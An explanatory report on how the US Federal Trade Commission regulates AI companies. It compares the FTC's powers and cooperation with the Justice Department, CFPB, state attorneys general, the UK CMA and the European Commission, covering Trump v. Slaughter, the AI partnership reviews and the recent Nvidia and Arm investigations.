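# How the US Federal Trade Commission works with, and differs from, other regulators of AI

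## What the FTC can do about AI, and who shares the job

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency, founded in 1914, that enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the economy. No federal statute makes it a general regulator of artificial intelligence. A company can release a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many products) without an FTC license, and the FTC has no standing power to test the model before release. The agency applies general laws, about 80 statutes according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), to AI companies much as it does to car dealers and pharmacies.

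In the US, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the state attorneys general police the same companies as the FTC. So do its closest counterparts abroad, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. The FTC, the Justice Department, the CMA and the European Commission signed a joint statement on competition in generative AI on 23 July 2024, but each can act only under its own law.

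### The laws the FTC applies

The FTC's main power over AI comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Under the test the FTC has used since the 1980s, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The statute defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can therefore fairly easily act against a company that exaggerates what its chatbot can do. Acting against a company that has a risky model but hasn't lied about it is much harder, because the FTC must show the likely injury and weigh it against the product's benefits.

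The merger laws, chiefly the Clayton Act, bar acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Parties to large acquisitions must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing. These notification rules may not cover AI partnerships, which are investment, cloud, licensing or hiring deals, short of an ordinary takeover, between a large technology company and an AI developer.

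The FTC also enforces statutes on particular subjects. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13, including chatbots, to get a parent's consent before collecting their data. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC has enforced this requirement since May 2026.

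### Its tools

The FTC's mildest tool is the 6(b) order, a compulsory demand for information that lets it study an industry without alleging a violation. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies. The Federal Trade Commission (2026) told the Senate Commerce Committee in April that it wanted to know how the companies test chatbots that act as companions, how they limit harm to children and teenagers, and what they tell parents. A 6(b) study usually ends in a report and cannot make a company change anything, though the FTC may then investigate what it has learned.

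When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue compulsory demands for documents, written answers and testimony. In consumer protection cases these are civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC needs a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction, or it can bring a case before its own administrative judge, with an appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. Two rulings have narrowed these routes. The former FTC official Monica Vaca described them at an August 2026 conference, recorded in the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur’s Report “The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter”* (2026). In *Shire ViroPharma*, the Third Circuit held that the FTC cannot sue in federal court over conduct that has already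 ended and is not about to recur. In *Intuit*, decided in 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC cannot try deceptive advertising cases before its own judge, because they resemble common-law fraud and so belong in a federal court. Both are regional courts, but the *Intuit* ruling may affect companies based outside the Fifth Circuit. A company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and most AI companies do business in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit.

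The FTC also has limited power to fine companies or win refunds. A first violation of Section 5 carries no fine, but the FTC can generally seek civil penalties when a company breaks a specific rule, a statute that provides for them, or an earlier FTC order.

That last condition is why settlements matter. Most FTC cases end in one, and breaching the resulting order can bring penalties that the original conduct could not. Workado had advertised an AI-text detector as nearly 99 percent accurate when, the FTC alleged, it did no better than a coin flip. The settlement order forbids the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC can also set aside an order, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce large numbers of customer reviews. The agency decided that its complaint had failed to show a likely injury or account for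 the tool's obvious benefits, both of which the unfairness test requires.

Finally, the FTC issues policy statements, which explain how it reads a law but do not themselves bind companies or courts. A February 2026 statement explains when websites may keep children's data solely to verify age without violating COPPA. A company that relies on it can expect the current FTC not to take action against it, but later commissioners can withdraw the statement. This has happened with policy statements on the competition half of Section 5. At the August conference, former commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen complained that they had been on again, off again and on again.

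### What the other five can do

The table compares the six regulators' main legal powers, not how often they use them.

| Regulator | Competition law | Consumer protection | Criminal powers | Power over banks | Power to set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Civil cases under Section 5 and the merger laws | Section 5 in most industries, plus specific statutes | None; refers cases to prosecutors | None under Section 5, which exempts banks | Yes for unfair or deceptive practices, by a slow procedure; quicker under statutes such as COPPA |
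| Justice Department Antitrust Division | Civil cases under the Sherman Act and the merger laws | None; other parts of the department handle it | Prosecutes price-fixing, bid-rigging and market-sharing | Antitrust law, including review of bank mergers | None; publishes guidelines |
| CFPB | None | Unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance | None; refers cases to prosecutors | Examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets | Yes, for consumer financial products |
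| State attorneys general | State antitrust law; can also sue under federal antitrust law | State consumer protection law | Varies by state | Can enforce some state laws in court, within federal limits | Some can write rules; legislatures can pass AI statutes |
| CMA | Cartels, abuse of dominance, mergers, whole-market investigations | Decides cases itself and can fine up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Can prosecute individuals for cartels | Competition and consumer law, but no supervision of banks' soundness | Conduct requirements for large digital firms that it designates |
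| European Commission | Cartels, abuse of dominance, mergers, state aid | Mostly coordinates national authorities | None | Competition and state aid law; the European Central Bank supervises large banks | Enforces standing duties on designated platforms and on general-purpose AI models |

Of the three federal agencies, only the Justice Department can seek prison sentences. Under the Take It Down Act, for example, federal prosecutors pursue the people who publish the images, while the FTC pursues platforms that fail to remove them. The FTC and the department's Antitrust Division have overlapping powers over mergers, so they use a procedure called clearance to decide which of them will investigate a company or deal. The Tunney Act requires a federal judge to decide whether an Antitrust Division settlement is in the public interest, but an in-house FTC settlement needs no judge's approval. Unlike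 the FTC, the Antitrust Division has no 6(b) power and cannot sue a company merely for deceiving its customers.

The CFPB can send examiners into a large bank without suspecting a violation, so it could examine an AI lending model before anyone complains. It has no authority over chatbots that don't offer financial products or services.

Each state attorney general enforces a state consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Adam Gitlin, who heads antitrust enforcement for the District of Columbia's attorney general, told the August conference that many of these laws are "baby FTC Acts" modeled on the federal one. Many also allow fines for a first offense, which Section 5 does not. But Gitlin said that few states can run studies like the FTC's, and that states can see only cursory information from merger filings unless the companies agree to share more. Federal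 law can also preempt, or displace, a state's AI statute, which would stop the state from enforcing it.

The CMA and the European Commission can prohibit a merger by their own decision, which the companies can then appeal. The FTC in practice has to persuade a federal judge to stop a deal before it closes. Both European regulators can also impose ongoing duties on the largest digital firms. The FTC has no equivalent power, and when it tried to ban most noncompete clauses by rule, a federal court in Texas ruled in 2024 that it had no authority to write competition rules of that kind. The FTC's advantage is its broader remit. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, pointed out at the conference that it is the only federal body that handles competition, consumer protection and data protection together. In Britain and the EU, separate authorities are mainly responsible for data protection.

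### *Trump v. Slaughter* and control of the FTC

The FTC also used to differ from the Justice Department because the president could not dismiss FTC leaders over policy. Congress gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and so lay outside the president's executive power.

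In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on his behalf. In Roberts's view, the FTC exercises that power because it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in the name of the United States. The Court therefore struck down the commissioners' removal protection and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

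Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes her main points: no constitutional provision specifically addresses removal, the Convention did not debate it, and early opinion was more divided than the majority acknowledged. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but considered much of the FTC's work legislative and judicial. That view raises further problems for in-house trials because, as the law professor Joshua Sarnoff argued in August, a judge who depends on the executive may not give a defendant due process.

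FTC commissioners are now in effect at-will employees, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The president still has no vote on whether to sue an AI company, but he can dismiss a commissioner whose vote he dislikes. Presidents have also been able to dismiss the CFPB's director at will since a 2020 ruling, and they could always dismiss the Antitrust Division's leaders. All three federal agencies therefore answer to the president, unlike the state attorneys general. The FTC was already aligning itself with the president before the Supreme Court ruled. In its April testimony, it called itself "the Trump-Vance FTC" and said it had often been "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities.

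The law still provides for five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, but it does not require the president to fill vacant seats. Two Republicans held office at the start of December 2026. In April they were Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador, who both told senators that they would leave quietly if a Democratic president fired them in 2029 (Vasant and Weingarten, 2026, *US FTC chair, commissioner concede to leaving quietly if fired*). A third Republican, Christopher Mufarrige, may join them. He heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, and the White House chose him after dropping its first choice to replace Melissa Holyoak, who left to become US attorney for Utah (Dayen, 2026, *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC*). His Senate hearing was set for 1 December, as the administration hurried to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of Congress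 in January (Godoy, 2026, *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*). Under the FTC Act, the remaining commissioners keep all of the agency's powers despite the vacancies, according to the law firm Steptoe's *And Then There Were Two*.

Former commissioners disagree about what the FTC lost with removal protection. Slaughter told the August conference that the protection had guarded commissioners against pressure to please the president and had kept minority-party members on the commission. Majorities then had to answer objections before a court raised them, and had a reason to seek compromises that would outlast a change of government. Jon Leibowitz, a former chairman, largely agreed. He added that the public could read about the FTC's internal disagreements in its dissents, while the Antitrust Division's arguments stay private. Ohlhausen, a Republican former acting chair,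 accepted most of these benefits but credited them to the agency's customs, some of which she thought had begun to break down under President Biden. She wants Congress to write more specific laws, like COPPA. Leibowitz would extend the Tunney Act to FTC settlements, at least while the agency has no bipartisan membership.

It is hard to tell from history whether law or custom protected commissioners from being fired for their views, because the two operated together for ninety years. The Rytr order gives Slaughter's side some support. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from the original complaint when Democrats held the majority and a Democratic president could not lawfully fire them for it. A year later, the FTC adopted their view. Kovacic described two possible futures at the conference. In one, presidents use the removal power only for real misconduct, because they respect what the agency can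 do when courts trust its judgment. In the other, presidents of both parties use it to remove anyone who obstructs them. President Trump fired both Democrats and has left their seats vacant, which fits the second future better.

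## The July 2024 joint statement and what London, Brussels and Washington did next

Margrethe Vestager signed the joint statement of 23 July 2024 for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Jonathan Kanter for the Justice Department and Lina Khan, then the chair, for the FTC. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) described three risks to competition. A few companies may control the specialized chips, computing power, data and expert staff that developers need to build foundation models. Large digital companies may extend their existing power into AI, for instance because they control the channels through which people get it. And major firms could use AI partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

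The joint statement sets out three principles. Fair dealing means powerful firms should not use tactics that shut others out. Interoperability means AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the four authorities promised to closely examine any claim that this would harm privacy or security. Choice means customers should be able to switch. Under this principle, the authorities also said they would check that partnerships between incumbents and newcomers are not "sidestepping merger enforcement".

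The statement names no company and creates no duty to share evidence. The signatories said only that they were working to share an understanding of the issues "as appropriate", and that their decisions "will always remain sovereign and independent". A passage on consumer protection lists only the authorities with powers in that area, which are the CMA, the Justice Department and the FTC. It omits the European Commission because in the EU those powers lie mainly with national authorities.

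Authorities cooperate on actual cases in other ways. Since 2021 EU and US officials have compared their approaches in a Joint Technology Competition Policy Dialogue, but such talks don't let one authority give another a company's confidential documents. The authorities usually need the company to sign a waiver first. Merging companies often sign because they want the reviews to be coordinated, but a company that expects one authority to be tougher than another has less reason to.

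### Three reviews of Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a US company that had developed a foundation model and a chatbot called Pi, was already under review when the four officials signed. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It hired almost the whole team and obtained a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology, for which it paid $650 million, according to Engadget's *FTC launches an antitrust probe into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI*. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued with a different business. Lawyers call this kind of deal an "acqui-hire".

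In Britain, the first legal question was whether two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct. An enterprise in UK merger law is a set of business activities and need not be a whole company. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is the core of the business. It concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how may count as a merger even if the buyer gets nothing else. Microsoft also got access to Inflection's intellectual property, which let the team continue its old plans at Microsoft.

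The deal also passed the required size test because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 percent of UK visits to chatbots. The CMA reached that share by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT the deal would probably have failed this test, since Inflection added at most five percentage points.

The CMA then asked whether the deal harmed competition. It found that Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Competitors did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and they could copy the features if customers came to value them. Potential business customers did not find anything in Inflection's model that made it more attractive than established rivals. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after it formally opened the inquiry, according to the timetable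 in the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

The Commission also thought the deal was in substance a merger. In a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), it said Microsoft had obtained all the assets needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. EU law calls such a change of control a "concentration". But the deal fell below the EU's notification thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state either. In July the Commission therefore invited member states to request a review under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets them ask it to examine a deal that is too small for the ordinary rules. Seven member states made the request.

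On 3 September, the day before the CMA's clearance, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission may not accept a referral from a national authority that could not review the deal under its own law. The case, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), concerned the US genetics company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests with no revenue in Europe. The Court reasoned that companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review, and by whom. All seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would take no decision.

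The Dutch competition authority (ACM) had been one of the seven. In its *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, its chairman said he had wanted an investigation because it remained to be seen whether the deal would hurt Dutch consumers. The authority asked for a "call-in power" to examine selected small deals and refer them to Brussels. Italy already has such a power, and the Commission used an Italian referral to review Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai. Nvidia is challenging that referral in court, with a hearing in March 2026, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

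In the US, the press reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid having to notify it under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. Microsoft told GeekWire that it was confident it had complied. The Act covers acquisitions of shares or assets, and the notification threshold in 2024 was about $119 million. A non-exclusive license combined with job offers does not clearly count as an acquisition of "assets", and Goodwin considers the question unsettled. The FTC can also challenge deals that did not require notification, but the Clayton Act too requires an acquisition of shares or assets, so the same doubt arises.

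The FTC has not announced a result. By mid-2026 neither US agency had taken enforcement action against any acqui-hire, though the deals had grown. Nvidia, for example, licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its leaders in a $20 billion deal. Goodwin suggests that the agencies may expect to lose unless they can prove deliberate evasion. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was starting to examine acqui-hires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, as Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported. He also said no single rule would fit every deal but the FTC might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026).

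Regulators in London, Brussels and Washington therefore all suspected the kind of sidestepping that the joint statement warned about, but only the CMA published a view on whether the deal harmed competition. The obstacle elsewhere was jurisdiction, which a joint statement cannot change.

### The partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic

The larger AI partnerships raised a different problem, because the developers kept their staff. In Britain, the CMA can review a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company's policy, which is less than control. It can also review a later move from material influence to de facto control, where the investor decides the policy in practice.

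Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI from the beginning, which Microsoft admitted. But the CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence. The CMA could examine only whether the influence had since increased to de facto control. It began doing so in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, possibly with Microsoft's help.

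The CMA took fifteen months to decide. During that time, in January 2025, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, which was a major factor in the CMA's finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The two Anthropic cases were simpler. Amazon and Google had each invested in the company, supplied it with computing power and secured a right to be consulted on important business matters. The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights only during its Amazon inquiry, from a side letter described in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Google. It closed the Amazon case with a short notice, *Amazon/Anthropic FNTQ* (2024). The full decision, which Competition Intelligence (2024) quotes, explains that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the two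 companies' combined share of supply was below 25 percent. The CMA therefore never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence. It did decide that question for Google and found no material influence, according to the decision quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation* (2024). The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) records the outcome.

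| Partnership | Authority | Question asked | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA | Does the deal qualify for merger review? | No; too small under UK tests | 27 September 2024 |
| Google–Anthropic | CMA | Does the deal qualify for merger review? | No; no material influence | 19 November 2024 |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA | Has Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No; does not qualify for review | 5 March 2025 |
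| All three | Federal Trade Commission | How do the partnerships work, and what might they do to competition? | Staff report; no finding on legality | 17 January 2025 |

The European Commission is missing from the table because it published no merger decision on any of the three. Vestager said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. Those rules do not cover influence short of control. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 treat minority shareholdings as a possible source of harm, but guidelines cannot widen the range of deals it may review.

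The FTC chose to study the partnerships, so it did not have to show that they were mergers. In January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a staff report a year later, it put the total investment in the three partnerships at more than $20 billion. In return the cloud companies received equity, revenue shares, and varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. They also shared technical and business information, which one cloud company described as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

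Staff then listed three "areas to watch". The partnerships might make it harder for other developers to get computing power or engineers. They might also make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to change cloud provider, since moving AI systems between specialized chips can take a long time. And the cloud companies might use their partners' confidential information to build competing models. The report draws on internal documents and is more detailed than the CMA's short Anthropic decisions. But it covers only three deals among five companies, and staff said that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond its scope.

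That limitation was the basis of Ferguson's dissent. All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but Ferguson (2025), joined by Holyoak, objected to the chapter on areas to watch in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He argued that a quick, narrow study could not support predictions about the industry and that readers should skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His complaint is partly fair, because the report shows that the investors could harm competition, not that they have. But it would be odd to gather such evidence without naming the risks it suggests, and the staff hedged them heavily. Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman three days later, himself wrote that the FTC must ensure that large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to blunt competition.

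### The relationship since 2025

Ferguson's FTC does not appear to have withdrawn the joint statement or endorsed it again. Of the four signatories, only Cardell was still in her post in spring 2026. But the FTC still acts on some of the concerns raised in the statement, including those about AI partnerships. It has looked at acqui-hires and continued an investigation of Microsoft that began under Khan. Fortune (2025) reported that about a third of the FTC's questions in that investigation concerned AI, including whether Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI.

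The FTC is much less friendly toward European digital regulation. In August 2025 Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, about three foreign laws. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act regulate harmful online content, while Britain's Investigatory Powers Act can require companies to give the authorities access to encrypted data. He warned that companies might violate Section 5 if they censored Americans or weakened their data security to satisfy such laws. For example, a messaging service that promised strong encryption and then weakened it for a foreign government could be deceiving its American users.

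None of those three laws is a competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which places standing duties on the largest platforms, is closer to the subject of the joint statement. In April 2026 the European Commission used it to propose that Google give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. The proposal applies the interoperability principle that the FTC signed up to in 2024, but Goodwin notes that the US continues to object to the Act.

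The European Commission has also ordered Meta to change its conduct during an investigation, which the FTC could not have done without a court injunction. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival general-purpose AI assistants from its WhatsApp business service, which left Meta AI as the only assistant there from January 2026. When the Commission objected, Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission provisionally considered as bad as a ban. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. It had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, and it argued that competition in a fast-moving market can disappear before a final decision. Meta said it would appeal.

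In May 2026, Britain's CMA opened an investigation into whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software. If Microsoft does, the CMA can impose conduct requirements on it. The main complaint is that Microsoft's licensing terms make its software more expensive to run on competitors' clouds. AI is also part of the case because Microsoft is building it into the same software. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reported that responses to the investigation raised this issue. The FTC is looking at similar licensing complaints, but it would have to prove a violation before it could win any change in Microsoft's terms.

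The UK has moved somewhat closer to the US on mergers. Under government pressure to support growth, the CMA blocked no deals in 2025, and it now generally waits to see what other authorities do about mergers in worldwide markets. But the two countries can still disagree. In February 2026 the US Justice Department cleared the merger of the photo agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock without conditions, partly because AI image generators now compete with them. Three months later the CMA required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business.

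### The request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 AI companies asked for permission to cooperate on slowing down, which the joint statement had not foreseen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development and for an exemption from the law that normally bans such agreements between competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months and cause billions of dollars in damage. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, so the companies would have to act together. But an agreement among competitors to hold back better products is close to the center of what antitrust law forbids.

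Good intentions are a weak defense for an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would risk the same ruling.

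Ferguson was hostile to the idea. Speaking for himself, he said on 15 September that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", though he noted that the president would set AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and that the administration was calling the effort "moat-digging". Senators had already tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

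Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several routes under existing law allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC have been considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors since February 2026. Some of the specialists suggested that companies describe a plan to either agency and ask in advance whether it would object. This route seems better suited to shared safety tests than to an agreement to delay new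 models, which would restrict competition directly.

Ferguson's suspicion does not refute Amodei's argument, since the incumbents could benefit from their request and still be right about the danger. But it is a reason not to let the companies set the terms of any slowdown themselves. Teresa Ribera, who succeeded Vestager as the EU's competition chief, disputes the premise. She argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, and also raised the need to regulate AI companies. Her view matters to the companies even if Congress grants their request, because a US exemption would not bind the Commission or the CMA. Both can punish agreements made abroad that restrict competition in their own markets.

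## Dividing AI work with the Justice Department and the CFPB

The FTC and the Justice Department both signed the July 2024 statement, but normally only one of them investigates a given AI company under the antitrust laws. Their antitrust authority has overlapped since 1914. Congress passed the first antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890 and left its enforcement to the Justice Department. By the early 1910s, as Ferguson recounted in a speech, Congress was dissatisfied with the courts' narrow reading of the law and with the department's enforcement. Congress then passed the Clayton Act and created the FTC, but let the department keep its antitrust work.

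### How clearance works

No statute specifies whether the FTC or the Justice Department reviews a merger, as Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has complained. After the companies report a large deal, the agency that wants to investigate asks the other for clearance. The agencies also do this before investigating a company's conduct. The other agency usually doesn't object.

When the FTC and the Justice Department both want a case, they compare their experience of the industry. Steptoe's *Two agencies are better than one* lists health care, pharmaceuticals, food and some technology among the FTC's usual subjects, and defense, agriculture and beer among the Justice Department's. Only the department handles criminal cases and those involving banks, railroads and airlines. Technology companies are harder to place because they move into new industries. If the staff cannot agree, the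 heads of the two agencies have to negotiate, and no outside body settles the matter.

Delay matters most in mergers. The agencies have 30 days after notification to issue a "second request", a long demand for documents that keeps the companies from closing the deal while they comply. Steptoe notes that a clearance dispute can use up days or weeks of that period. Disputes over conduct cases can last months. In 2002 the agencies tried to prevent such disputes with a written list dividing industries between them, but they dropped it within months because the chair of the Senate subcommittee that funded them objected.

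Clearance also doesn't require the agencies to agree about the law. In 2019 the Justice Department sided in court with the chipmaker Qualcomm against the FTC, which had sued the company over its patent licensing. The FTC lost on appeal the next year.

### The June 2024 division

In June 2024 the agencies agreed that the Justice Department would lead on Nvidia and the FTC on Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI face potential US antitrust probes*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. The FTC already had experience with OpenAI, having investigated the company on consumer protection grounds since 2023 and begun studying its partnership with Microsoft. Experience was a less obvious guide for Microsoft because both agencies had dealt with the company. The Justice Department had brought a monopoly case against it in 1998, and the FTC had tried to stop its purchase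 of the game company Activision in 2022.

The agencies had made a similar bargain over the largest technology companies in 2019.

| Company | Agency | Division | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Justice Department | 2019 | Lawsuits in 2020 and 2023; judges found illegal monopolies in search (2024) and advertising technology (2025) |
| Meta | FTC | 2019 | Lawsuit in December 2020; the FTC lost at trial in November 2025 |
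| Amazon | FTC | 2019 | Lawsuit in September 2023 |
| Apple | Justice Department | 2019 | Lawsuit in March 2024 |
| Nvidia | Justice Department | 2024 | Investigation continuing in October 2026; no known lawsuit |
| Microsoft | FTC | 2024 | Investigation of cloud, software licensing and AI; no known lawsuit |
| OpenAI | FTC | 2024 | Staff report on AI partnerships in January 2025; no known antitrust lawsuit |

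The 2024 division has led to no known antitrust lawsuit in more than two years, whereas the 2019 division led to two within eighteen months. This does not yet prove neglect, since the Amazon and Apple cases each took more than four years to reach court. But the AI market has changed a great deal since 2024, and a lawsuit filed now would still take years to reach a judgment.

The agreement covered only antitrust. The Antitrust Division has no power to investigate whether a company misleads or injures consumers, so the FTC doesn't need its clearance to do so. In September 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) covered an inquiry of this kind into both companies.

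### Arm and Hugging Face

Two investigations that became public in 2026 test whether the division still holds. Early in the year, the FTC told the British chip designer Arm that it was under investigation and must preserve documents, according to *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. Arm sells processor designs and licenses the instruction set, the code through which software communicates with a processor. Historically it did not make chips, but in March it announced plans to design its own processors, which would compete with its customers' chips. The FTC wants to know whether Arm will refuse licenses to these customers or give them worse ones.

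Qualcomm made similar accusations to the European Commission in 2024, and South Korean officials searched Arm's Seoul offices in 2025. Arm calls Qualcomm's allegations a "desperate and underhanded attempt" to gain leverage in a commercial dispute. Other customers, including Google and Amazon, have welcomed Arm's plans. The FTC would also face a legal difficulty, because US courts rarely require a company to supply its rivals and the theory in the report is partly about what Arm might do in the future. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found that Arm had already withdrawn or degraded licenses it used to sell on good terms.

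The FTC took the Arm case, although the Justice Department has Nvidia and Arm's technology is also used in AI data centers. The 2024 agreement divided up companies rather than industries. The FTC had studied Arm closely when it sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying it, so the choice fits the usual practice of giving a case to the agency with relevant experience.

The Justice Department is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models and data. Nvidia announced the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and expects to close it in the first half of 2027. The department wants to know if the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and if Nvidia could use the platform to hurt its rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Presumably Nvidia could do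 so, for example, by making models easier to run on its own chips than on a competitor's. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and to support other companies' chips and clouds.

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million developers as users, according to 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. By late October the Justice Department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge. This is weak evidence about the outcome, because the agencies seldom announce second requests themselves.

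The Hugging Face questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and covers its acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and its sales methods. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials are also asking whether Nvidia arranged the deal as a license to avoid merger review. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese account of the Reuters reporting, adds that they want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The department is also reviewing two of Nvidia's software purchases, Run:ai and SchedMD, whose open-source program schedules work on supercomputers.

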